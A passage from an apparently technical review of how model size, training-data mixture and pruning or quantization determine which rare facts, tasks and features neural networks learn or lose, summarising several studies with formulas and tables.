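The evidence that syntax comes first is less direct. Early in training, the loss fell by similar amounts for all four classes, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the learning of syntax. But a model that had only learned which answers are common would also improve on every class. The smallest models did something like this. They got about 7% of the questions about the city of employment right when they could answer almost nothing else, because the answer was New York 7% of the time. The biographies also came from templates, so their syntax was much simpler than ordinary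 English syntax.

The order depended on variety as well as frequency. Small models learned attributes with less variety, such as a person's university major, before attributes with more. This fits the idea of marginal value, since a fact with fewer likely answers takes fewer bits to store.

The researchers also trained models on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. The smaller models again failed on the rarer facts, and larger models answered more of these correctly. This test is closer to real use but less exact because the researchers estimated each fact's frequency from the popularity of its answer.

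### Frequency times strength

Tasks differ from single facts because a model can learn part of a task. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked out which parts a small network keeps. In their simplified setting, a network performs several tasks, each depending on its own set of features. All the tasks share one layer with room for $N$ features. A feature's strength, $\lambda$, is how much of its task's error disappears when the network represents the feature.

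The utility of a feature is its strength multiplied by the frequency of its task, $\pi$:

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j},$$

where $k$ is the task and $j$ is the feature within it. Huang and colleagues proved that the layer with the lowest loss keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility. This is the marginal-value rule again, in a case where every feature takes the same amount of room.

In an example with two tasks, each task has five features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25, and a feature's utility is its strength times its task's share of the data. If the rare task makes up 5% of the data, its strongest feature has a utility of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. This ranks below even the common task's fourth feature, which has a utility of 0.95 × 1/16, or about 0.059. If the rare task's share rises to 12%, its strongest feature moves up from fifth place to third.

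| Place | Rare task is 5% of data | Utility | Rare task is 12% of data | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, feature 1 | 0.950 | Common task, feature 1 | 0.880 |
| 2 | Common task, feature 2 | 0.238 | Common task, feature 2 | 0.220 |
| 3 | Common task, feature 3 | 0.106 | **Rare task, feature 1** | 0.120 |
| 4 | Common task, feature 4 | 0.059 | Common task, feature 3 | 0.098 |
| 5 | **Rare task, feature 1** | 0.050 | Common task, feature 4 | 0.055 |
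| 6 | Common task, feature 5 | 0.038 | Common task, feature 5 | 0.035 |

When the layer has room for four features and the rare task makes up 5% of the data, the network removes 97% of the error on the common task and none of the error on the rare one. If the rare task's share rises to 12%, the network removes 68% of the error on the rare task, and the figure for the common task falls only to 93%.

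Trained networks followed the rule closely. In the cleanest test, each of 32 tasks had a single feature, and a network with room for $N$ features learned almost exactly the $N$ most common tasks. The rule also predicted the loss well when each task had several features.

Huang and colleagues then varied the complexity of the tasks, meaning how many features a network needs to perform most of the task, and made the rarest tasks the most complex. The order in which networks learned features no longer followed frequency alone. Networks learned the third feature of the rarest and most complex task before some of the later features of more common tasks. So "rare material first" is a good approximation when tasks are similar, but utility determines the order.

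### Learning and forgetting between examples

The rule for utility describes where training should end up, but not how a network learns something it rarely sees. In one of these experiments, the rarest task made up only 0.25% of the data. The network processes hundreds of examples of other tasks between two examples of the rarest one, and each can change the same weights.

The smallest possible case has one neuron and two unrelated tasks. The neuron points in some direction, at an angle $\theta$ from the direction that suits the common task. An example of the rare task increases the angle, and each example of the common task pulls it back. When the angle is small, what remains after $G$ common examples is about

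$$\theta_G \approx \theta_0\, e^{-2\eta G},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta$ is 0.01, the neuron keeps 82% of the change after 10 common examples, 14% after 100 and less than 0.01% after 500. By then, the next rare example has to start almost from nothing. With two neurons, one can settle on each task, and the rare one survives.

A wider network escapes this cycle because it can learn the common tasks almost completely. Common tasks change the weights only to the extent that the network still makes errors on them, so once those errors are small, the updates become weak and barely change the rest of the layer. A narrow network always has errors left to reduce on the common tasks, so those tasks keep changing every weight.

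The network also has to be wide enough that the rare feature is worth more than the least useful common feature it would otherwise store. In the example with the rare task at 5%, the rare feature has a utility of 0.050. In a layer of four, the last place goes to a common feature with a utility of 0.059, so if an update puts the rare feature there instead, further training reverses the change. In a layer of five, the common feature that would otherwise take the last place has a utility of only 0.038, so the rare feature stays.

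Huang and colleagues tested the cycle by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch. This changed the gaps between rare examples but not their total number. Narrow networks learned some of the rare task from each batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept enough to build on. Longer gaps did more damage at every width, but far more in narrow networks.

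Pan and colleagues found a related effect when they taught new facts to models that already held old ones. After learning the new facts in question-and-answer form, a model filled to half its capacity still answered every question about the old facts, while a model at full capacity answered 89.9% of them. The full model answered 94.5% when the new facts came in the same style as the original training text. The researchers think learning an unfamiliar format used some of the limited capacity.

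### Tests in language models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in real language models. They used the OLMo training code to train models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added examples of two artificial tasks to this text, which could not have appeared elsewhere in the training data.

Both tasks assigned a hidden number from 0 to 99 to each of 100 randomly chosen tokens. In the comparison task, each example was two of these tokens followed by a word indicating whether the first token's number was smaller. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" meant that it was. In the addition task, the third token was the one whose number equalled the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, minus 100 if the sum went over 99. The researchers held back half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task, so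 a model could succeed on those only by working out the hidden numbers.

The frequency of the inserted examples ranged from $7.8 \times 10^{-3}$ to $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$, roughly from a thousand examples in every batch to one in every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a model would see only about 5,000 of them in the whole run. The larger models learned the comparison task at much lower frequencies than the smaller ones, and also solved the held-back examples. On the addition task, only the larger models at the higher frequencies went from memorizing examples to solving new ones.

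The researchers then kept the frequency of examples constant and varied the gaps between them. They inserted one example in every batch, or 10 examples in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 examples in every hundredth. Longer gaps led to a higher loss on the task. Frequency alone can't explain this result, which is good evidence that the models forgot some of the task between examples.

The internal measurements are consistent with this account, though some are more convincing than others. In a model that had clearly learned the comparison task, the researchers found a single direction that encoded the order of the hidden numbers. When they replaced one token's position along that direction with another's, the model gave the answer that fitted the new number 96% of the time. Larger models, and models that saw the task more often, developed this kind of structure faster.

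The researchers also measured interference directly, using the neurons most involved in the comparison task. They compared the gradient from ordinary text, which is the direction in which that text would change the weights during training, with the gradient that would best improve the task. A similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model (standard deviation 0.09) and almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model (standard deviation 0.02).

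Huang and colleagues interpret the higher figure as interference from random collisions between the two directions. The figure shows that ordinary text disturbs the task's neurons more in the small model. But a positive similarity should, if anything, push the weights in a helpful direction on average, so the harm would have to come from the large swings between batches. The experiment with longer gaps is better evidence of forgetting.

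### What more data can fix

A small model may be behind a larger one only because it learns more slowly, in which case more training would close the gap. Otherwise the gap would remain after any amount of training. Huang and colleagues separate these cases with a standard formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

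With unlimited data, the formula's last term disappears but the middle one stays. If a small model with unlimited data would match a larger model trained on a normal amount, more data is enough. Otherwise, closing the remaining gap requires more parameters. The formula summarizes only average results, and it may not hold for unlimited data.

Both cases appeared in the OLMo experiments. When each batch contained about 10 to 100 examples of the comparison task, models of all sizes had nearly the same loss on the task at a given loss on ordinary text, though the larger models got there sooner. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped following this pattern one after another, and their loss on the task levelled off while that of the larger models kept falling.

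The simplified networks give stronger evidence that some gaps are permanent. Training them ten times longer, for a million steps, didn't improve performance at all on the tasks beyond a network's capacity. The OLMo runs ended at 210 billion tokens, so their plateaus might not be permanent.

Adding more data in the same mixture leaves the ranking of features unchanged, but giving a rare task a larger share of the data moves its features up, as in the example where the share rose from 5% to 12%. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising the share may be a more efficient way to teach a particular task than building a larger model. They chose simplified tasks that even their small networks could represent, so the small networks failed because of what else was in the data.

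These results may not carry over fully to large models trained on ordinary text. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test models trained for unusually long relative to their size, as many small commercial models are. The inserted tasks had almost nothing in common with the surrounding text, and the simplified tasks shared no features. But much rare material in real text shares features with common material. A rare dialect of a common language, for example, uses much of the same grammar, so a small model might learn it more easily than its frequency suggests.

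There is also less evidence on complexity than the paper's abstract implies. According to the abstract, only the larger OLMo models learned the "infrequent and complex tasks", but the researchers deliberately varied complexity only in the simplified networks, because they found it hard to define for natural tasks. To compare model sizes, they inserted the addition task more than 3,000 times as often as the comparison task. This suggests that addition is harder to learn, but two tasks are too few to establish a rule.

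### Rare features in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to read the features inside a larger network, also miss rare concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each list of numbers inside the larger one as a sum of a few directions, which it selects from a long learned list called a dictionary. Many directions in the dictionary correspond to something recognizable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

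Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. Claude could name all the London boroughs when asked, but even in the largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Claude knew the missing boroughs, so the loss was in the autoencoder, which is itself a network with limited capacity.

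The size of the dictionary wasn't the only problem. About 65% of the features in the largest one were "dead", meaning they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with about 2% in the smallest. Some of the dead features may represent things too rare to appear in the sample. But most were probably unused, which would mean the autoencoder failed to learn some boroughs even though it had plenty of room for them.

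*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) offers one explanation. For a feature that doesn't interact with others, the average training update is proportional to how often the feature is active. If one feature is active on one input in a thousand and another on one in a million, the same error produces an average update a thousand times smaller for the rarer one. The paper proposes a training method that cancels out the effect of frequency, and reports that the method improves the learning of rare features. One of its tests uses artificial data with 16,384 features and a dictionary of the same size, so there was room for every feature.

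An autoencoder can also lose features because it is limited to using a few at a time. *Position* (2025) reports that when this limit is lower than the number of features present, the autoencoder merges several features into one or ignores some of them. The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues studied did much the same when they had too few dimensions.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) instead builds specialized autoencoders for rare concepts in particular subject areas. If an autoencoder trains mostly on text from one area, that area's concepts are no longer rare in its training data. This is the same remedy as giving a rare task a larger share of the data.

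These gaps matter for safety research, because Templeton and colleagues also found features related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. If researchers search a dictionary for a rare dangerous concept and find nothing, the model may still represent it.

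## Is material lost gradually or all at once?

A group of equally common facts can go from mostly known to almost unknown after a fairly small cut in a model's size or in how often the facts appear in the training text. A model's overall knowledge still shrinks gradually, because different facts are lost at different sizes. The best evidence comes from models trained on web text mixed with a smaller amount of fact-dense text. Developers usually train language models on such mixtures. In OLMo2, for example, less than 5% of the training text came from fact-dense sources, and less than 0.1% from Wikipedia.

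### A sudden change in recall

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of imaginary people, much like Allen-Zhu and Li's, into web text, mostly from FineWeb-Edu. They trained models with the Pythia architecture and 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test recall, they gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted only exact answers as correct. Random guessing would score 0.44%.

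The first experiment varied the size of the model, up to 410 million parameters, with 320,000 biographies making up 10% to 40% of the training text. Recall of the biographies stayed near zero until the model reached a critical size, then rose quickly above 60% as size increased further. The critical size was smaller when the biographies made up more of the text.

Recall changed in a similar way when they kept the model at 70 million parameters and varied the share of biographies. These are averages over three training runs:

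| Biographies' share of training text | Recall |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Recall changed more abruptly in a 410-million-parameter model trained on text that included 1.28 million biographies. The model recalled almost none of the facts in the biographies when they made up 30% of the text, but 80% when they made up 40%.

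Lack of room doesn't explain the failures. The 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits, not counting the names. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a 70-million-parameter model has room for about 140 million bits.

Recall stayed near zero even when Gu and colleagues trained the models for much longer. With biographies at 20% of the text, they trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times longer, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times, and the 410-million-parameter model four times longer, so that it saw each one about 200 times.

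At somewhat higher shares, longer training does help, but the amount needed rises steeply as the share falls. If a model only had to see each biography a fixed number of times, cutting the share from 30% to 25% would make training 1.2 times as long. An exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicts about 2.7 times as long, and the model actually needed more than double that prediction.

The loss on the biographies also changed abruptly. Loss reflects partial knowledge, so this change can't be explained by counting only exact answers, which can make a smooth improvement look like a jump. Performance on simple calculations changed abruptly too. The researchers added worked examples of finding the slope between two points to a collection of mathematical web pages, and mixed that collection with ordinary web text. Models again needed a certain size, or a certain share of mathematical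 text, before they learned the task. One model reached 60% accuracy after seeing fewer than 5% of the possible problems, so it had learned a method and not just memorized answers.

### Why a mixture produces a jump

Gu and colleagues explain the jump with an ideal learner that divides $M$ bits of capacity between biographies and web text according to marginal value.

Suppose each fact has frequency $p$ within the biographies. Storing one more bit about a fact removes one bit of loss each time the fact comes up, so it lowers the average loss on the biographies by $p$. If the biographies make up a share $r$ of the training text, the overall loss falls by $rp$. This reduction is the same for the last fact stored as for the first, because they are all equally frequent.

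If the model trains only on biographies that contain $H$ bits in total, its loss is therefore

$$L(M) = C + p\,(H - M) \quad\text{for } M \le H,$$

where $C$ is the loss that remains when the model knows everything. This is a straight line. A model with half the capacity stores half as much, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

Web text has diminishing returns, because its loss follows a power law, $C' + A M^{-\alpha}$. We get the marginal value of another bit from the slope of this curve, weighted by web text's share of the training data:

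$$(1-r)\,\frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

No capacity goes to the biographies as long as $rp$ is smaller than the value of additional capacity for web text. Once the model is large enough for the two values to be equal, every further bit goes to the biographies until the model has stored them all, because more capacity for web text would be worth less than $rp$.

For example, take $\alpha = 1$, and suppose that when web text has $m$ units of capacity, another unit for it is worth $100/m^2$. A unit used for facts is always worth 1, and all the facts together fill 2 units.

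| Total capacity | Spent on web text | Spent on facts | Facts stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | none |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | none |
| 11 | 10 | 1 | half |
| 12 | 10 | 2 | all |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | all |

A model with 10 units of capacity has room for five copies of every fact, yet it stores none. As its capacity grows, it goes from storing no facts to storing all of them over an increase equal to the size of the fact collection. For the 320,000 biographies, that increase would be about 7 million parameters, at 2 bits per parameter.

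In the weather example, the island's allocation would grow gradually once it began, because each bit used on the island would reduce the value of the next. Storing one of several equally frequent facts doesn't reduce the value of storing another, so the learner stores either none of them or as many as it can.

### The threshold frequency

For a small share $r$, the frequency of a fact in the whole training set is $rp$, and the condition above gives the lowest frequency at which an ideal learner stores it:

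$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

The exponent is $\alpha+1$ because the threshold depends on the slope of the web-text loss, which falls faster than the loss itself. In the numerical example, the exponent is 2. If the facts were four times as common, a unit of capacity used to store them would be worth 4, and the model would begin storing them at 5 units of capacity instead of 10.

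Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies, together making up 1% of the training text, which they divided into 100 groups of different frequencies. For each model size, they went through the groups from most to least common and took the threshold to be the frequency of the first group on which recall fell below 80%. The threshold fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.152. They separately measured how the loss on FineWeb-Edu fell with model size and found $\alpha \approx 0.283$, for which the theory predicts an exponent of 1.283.

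The measured and predicted exponents are close, but the difference is noticeable over a large change in size. A model with 410 million parameters is 5.86 times as large as one with 70 million. With the measured exponent, its threshold is lower by a factor of $5.86^{1.152}$, or about 7.7. With the predicted exponent, the factor is about 9.7. Either way, the threshold falls by a larger factor than the size grows, so a somewhat larger model can learn much rarer facts.

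The theory assumes that the model has trained long enough to reach the best allocation, but the largest models in the study may not have. The 6.9-billion-parameter model also needed a minimum share of biographies before it recalled them, but it trained on only 1 billion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 14 billion bits, so it was probably not short of capacity. The cycle of learning and forgetting between rare examples may explain that threshold better than limited capacity does.

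### Why real data looks smoother

In real collections of text, some facts appear more often than others, and some are harder to learn. As a model shrinks, it loses different facts at different sizes, so the total number it retains falls smoothly. Gu and colleagues accept that the jump may not be visible in a varied dataset, but they expect it to remain for individual facts.

Researchers looked for thresholds in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 open model families, using the obscure questions in PopQA. They used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for the frequency of each fact. For each model, they found roughly the lowest popularity above which it still answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. This cut-off fell as a power of model size, but at a different rate in each family.

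The result supports a power law in real models, but it doesn't show that recall drops abruptly, because the same method would also produce a cut-off if accuracy declined gradually with popularity. The relationship is also loose. When Gu and colleagues fitted it to 30 models and used it to estimate GPT-4's size, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

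*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how faithfully a model reproduced the details of scholarly papers. The model began to recall details instead of inventing plausible ones at about 90 citations per paper, but its recall became nearly perfect only above 1,248. Accuracy varied a lot from paper to paper within this fourteenfold range. The transition may look more gradual than it is, because a citation count is only a rough guide to how often a paper's details appear in the training text.

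Li tested models on factual questions graded by obscurity, and the results show how separate thresholds can add up to a smooth trend. At one level of obscurity, accuracy rises slowly at first as models get larger, then more steeply, then levels off. For more obscure questions, this rise happens at larger model sizes. Across all levels together, accuracy rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count.

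Whole subject areas can also lose capacity gradually. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) assumes that subject areas share basic skills but have their own specialized ones. Within each area, a model learns skills from the most used down to a cut-off, as in Michaud and colleagues' theory. Each skill is slightly less valuable than the one before, so no area has a large block of equally valuable skills to gain or lose at once. Giving an area more of the training data leads the model to learn a few more of that area's skills and fewer of the others'. A formula based partly on this competition for capacity fitted the measured losses of trained models better than earlier formulas did.

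### Dropping some facts to keep the rest

If a fact is just below the threshold, a developer can save it by making it more common. The simplest way is to give the fact collection a larger share of the training text, but that leaves less text for everything else. Gu and colleagues instead kept the share fixed and deleted some of the biographies at random, so the model saw each remaining person more often.

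They trained the 410-million-parameter model with biographies at 20% of the text and kept different numbers of the original 1.28 million:

| Biographies kept | Share of the original | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 100% | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 62.5% | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 25% | 23.5% |

Recall here appears to be a percentage of all 1.28 million biographies, including the deleted ones, which would explain why it falls when the model trains on fewer than 720,000. When trained on 320,000 people, the model learned almost everything in their biographies, but these made up only a quarter of the total.

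Keeping 720,000 items lowered average accuracy on five general benchmarks by 1.1 percentage points, compared with a model trained only on web text. Raising the share of the full collection to 30% lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, and recall stayed near zero.

Deleting biographies from the training data is a deliberate choice about what the model won't learn. When the researchers kept every biography, a model trained to minimize the loss learned almost none of them. When they deleted the biographies of 560,000 people, the model learned the equivalent of about 510,000 complete biographies. They chose the deletions at random, but a developer could keep the facts that matter most.

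These runs also provide a rough check on the threshold law. The change between 800,000 and 720,000 biographies puts the larger model's threshold between 0.25 and 0.28 millionths of the training text per biography, compared with about 0.8 to 0.9 millionths for the 70-million-parameter model. The threshold therefore fell about threefold, whereas the law implies a 7.7-fold drop. The larger model may not have trained for long enough, since it had seen each biography about 90 times near its threshold, compared with about 300 for the smaller one. The law is probably more reliable for the direction of the change than for its size.

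Deleting data also worked on real biographies. Gu and colleagues took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles about 275,000 people, added ten paraphrases of each, and continued training a 410-million-parameter model on text that was 10% this material. When they removed a random half of the people, the model learned four times as many birth dates.

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) provide independent support in *Cram Less to Fit More*. They used the training loss to select data with fewer facts and more equal fact frequencies. A 110-million-parameter model trained on the selected Wikipedia data memorized 1.3 times as many facts as one trained in the usual way, and matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full dataset.

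They also found that whenever the training facts contain more information than a model can hold, the model answers fewer questions correctly than its capacity allows. One possible reason is that partial knowledge of a fact also lowers the loss. If a model has room for half the bits in a set of equally common facts, it can reach the same loss by storing half the facts completely or by storing half the information about each. In the second case, it would recall far fewer facts exactly.

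### Saying the same thing in fewer words

Gu and colleagues' other remedy makes facts appear more often without removing anyone's biography. Each version of a Wikipedia biography is about 150 tokens long, but the name, birth date and occupation fit into one short line. The researchers added such lines to the collection and kept its share of the training text at 10%.

When the short lines added 10% to the length of the collection, they roughly doubled how often the model saw each birth date, and the model learned four times as many dates. When they added 30%, the frequency roughly tripled, and the model learned 20 times as many. The number of dates learned grew much more than the frequency did, as we would expect if many of the facts had been just below the threshold. General benchmark scores barely changed compared with the run without short lines.

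This remedy also makes facts that the short lines leave out, such as an actor's roles, rarer in training. Because the share of text was fixed, adding 30% in short lines meant the model saw the full paragraphs about 23% less often. Gu and colleagues tested only birth dates, so they didn't measure the effect on the omitted facts.

### What a small test model can miss

Developers often test training data on small models because training a large one on every candidate mixture would cost too much. The threshold makes this risky. If a dataset is too rare for the small model to learn, adding it appears to do nothing or even make the model slightly worse, although a larger model might learn most of it.

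The best mixture of training data seems to change with model size. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, trained models of several sizes on mathematics and knowledge data. On mathematics, going from the small model to the large one reduced the loss 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium. On knowledge data the ratio was 4.3, so a larger share of the gain came between the medium and large models. In a broader mixture, the best share of knowledge data rose with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code fell.

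A model with 55 billion parameters, of which it uses 1.2 billion for each token, scored 0.532 on a weighted average of seven benchmarks when trained on a data mixture that took account of model size. It scored 0.514 with a mixture chosen on small models and 0.496 with one designed by people.

Small models can be good guides to the average performance of larger ones. *Olmix* (2026) compared how small models and 1-billion-parameter models ranked the same data mixtures. The rank correlation was about 0.9 for small models with at least 15 million parameters and 0.73 for those with 1 million. But the rankings used an average over many tasks, which could hide a complete failure on one small dataset.

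Developers can also misjudge a dataset because of the training settings they use. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) points out that they usually test every dataset on the small model with the same settings, then tune the settings for the chosen dataset when they train the large model. A dataset can therefore look worse in the small test than it would with settings that suit it.

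The threshold law suggests a partial correction, which is to make the rare data more common in the small test than it will be in the final mixture. Gu and colleagues didn't try this, and the right multiple is uncertain. If a 70-million-parameter model stands in for a 410-million-parameter one, their results suggest anything from about three to eight times the rare data's share in the final mixture.

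## Which inputs suffer first when a trained model is shrunk?

Shrinking a model mostly changes its output on inputs it was already unsure about. Many of these inputs are rare, but others are ambiguous, mislabelled or hard, and researchers can only partly separate these causes. Rarity seems to be a weaker predictor of which inputs suffer after shrinking than it is for small models trained from scratch. One likely reason is that the usual methods for removing and rounding weights don't use the training loss.

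### How the methods select weights

The simplest pruning rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, a pruning method for language models, also considers how active each weight's input is on the calibration data. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, give its score for a weight as

$$\text{importance}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

where $X_j$ is the list of values that input $j$ takes across the calibration text, and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores. Take a weight of 0.5 whose input has a norm of 1, and a weight of 0.1 whose input has a norm of 10. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 first, but Wanda would remove the 0.5, because its score is 0.5 and the other's is 1.

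Reconstruction methods, such as SparseGPT for pruning and GPTQ for quantization, try to keep each layer's output the same. If $X$ holds a layer's inputs on the calibration text, they look for new weights $\hat W$ that make

$$\lVert WX - \hat W X\rVert^2$$

as small as possible. When they remove or round one weight, they adjust others to compensate.

Quantization affects every weight. The simplest version moves each weight to the nearest permitted value. With 4 bits, the gaps between permitted values are 17 times as wide as with 8 bits over the same range.

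None of these methods measures a weight's effect on the model's final output, and a weight that barely affects its own layer's output may still determine an answer several layers later. In methods that use calibration data, a weight's score does depend on how often its input is active, but only in that sample. If an input is 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest, its norm is a tenth of that of an input that is always 1. A weight on the rarer input must be ten times as large to get the same Wanda score. If an input is never active in the sample, its weights score zero, however useful they were in training.

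### Images whose labels change

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) is the study that much of the later work builds on. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They counted a test image as affected if the label given most often by a pruned set differed from the label given most often by the unpruned set, regardless of which label was correct.

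They removed weights by magnitude, gradually during training, so the remaining weights could adjust. They applied quantization only after training.

| Version | Accuracy | Classes affected unusually | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned, 32-bit | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
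| 16-bit | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| int8, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| int8, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

A class counts as unusually affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. Some classes gained relative to the overall change, but the classes that lost relative to it lost much more on average, so pruning concentrated the damage in a minority of classes.

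The 16-bit row suggests the size of the noise. Going from 32 to 16 bits should change almost nothing, yet 2,019 images got a new usual label, probably because the two sets of networks came from separate training runs. The test for classes would also flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes by chance. The results for 30% pruning are therefore hard to distinguish from no effect, while those for 90% pruning are far above the noise.

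Quantization did less damage than pruning. An int8 network takes up a quarter of the space of a 32-bit one, so the fairest comparison is with 70% pruning, which affected 372 classes, compared with 119 or 144 for int8. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes, even 90% pruning significantly affected only two.

To find out what the affected images had in common, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images, about half of them affected, without telling them which ones.

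| Volunteers' description | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a fine distinction between similar classes | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Shows several objects | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Label is wrong or inadequate | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Abstract, such as a cartoon or painting | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted | 13.7% | 14.4% |

The biggest difference was in images that required a fine distinction, such as between a bassinet and a cradle. These images are hard but not necessarily rare. Most ImageNet classes have the same number of training images, so class frequency can't explain much of the uneven damage, although unusual images within a class may still contribute to it.

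The unpruned networks also did poorly on the affected images, labelling 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. Some of this difference comes from how the researchers selected the images, because a usual label is easiest to change when it was only slightly more common than the alternative. Where the official label is wrong, a new answer may not be a loss.

### Rare groups of people

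Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) repeated the approach in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, using networks trained to identify blond people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training set, and blond people not labelled male made up 14%. Attributes uncommon in the training set were over-represented among the images affected by compression.

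The paper's main example is that 95% pruning raised the false positive rate by 49.5% for men but only 6.3% for everyone else, which it links to the scarcity of blond men. But a false positive here is a person without blond hair whom the network calls blond. Men without blond hair are common in CelebA, at about two-fifths of the training set. Applying the paper's relative changes to its starting rates gives a more complicated picture:

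| Error | Unpruned | 95% pruned | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men called blond | 0.93% | about 1.4% | 49.5% |
| Other non-blond people called blond | 4.12% | about 4.4% | 6.3% |
| Blond men missed | 62.65% | about 68% | 8.4% |
| Other blond people missed | 19.09% | about 27% | 40.3% |

Pruning raised the error rate less for blond men, the rare group, than for other blond people, in both percentage points and relative terms. Blond men also had less accuracy to lose, since the unpruned networks already misclassified most of them. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. These results are more consistent with a network that performs badly on rare cases from the start than with one that loses them first when pruned.

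Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical reason why small groups might still be more exposed. If pruning changes the weights by a total distance $d$, the rise in loss for group $a$ is at most

$$\lVert g_a\rVert\, d + \tfrac12\lambda_a d^2,$$

plus smaller terms. Here $g_a$ is the gradient of the group's loss at the end of training, and $\lambda_a$ is the sharpest curvature of that loss.

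Group size affects the first term. Training ends where the gradient for the whole dataset is about zero, so the groups' gradients, weighted by size, cancel out. If one group is 90% of the data and another is 10%, the smaller group's gradient must be about nine times as large. That group's loss could still fall, but only if the larger group's loss rose.

The second term depends partly on confidence. For a yes-or-no question, Tran and colleagues' limit on the curvature includes the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives one answer. This factor falls from 0.25 for an even guess to about 0.01 at 99% confidence.

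The formula gives only an upper limit on how much a group can lose, so it doesn't prove that the smaller group will lose more. When Tran and colleagues pruned models trained on face photographs, accuracy held steady or rose for the largest ethnic group, which made up 42% of the images, and fell sharply for a group that made up 7%. But the smaller group had much lower accuracy even before pruning, so we can't tell from this comparison whether its accuracy fell because it had fewer images or because its images were harder to classify.

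Better training can remove much of the damage. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) trained CelebA networks for longer and on 40 attributes at once. They pruned the smallest weights across the whole network instead of a fixed share from each layer. At 95% sparsity, average accuracy was 91.3%, slightly above the unpruned network's 90.4%. Bias, meaning how far the network exaggerates links between attributes such as sex and wearing a necktie, rose little until sparsity exceeded 90–95%.

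Unpruned networks predicted the less common value of each attribute about 90% as often as it occurred, while networks pruned to 99.5% sparsity predicted it about 81% as often. But their score for ranking images, which doesn't depend on the cut-off between yes and no, fell only from 80.5% to 79.7%. When Iofinova and colleagues reset the cut-off for each attribute, they almost eliminated the bias at up to 90% sparsity. So a pruned network can predict the less common values too rarely while still holding most of the information it needs to recognize them.

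### Answers that flip

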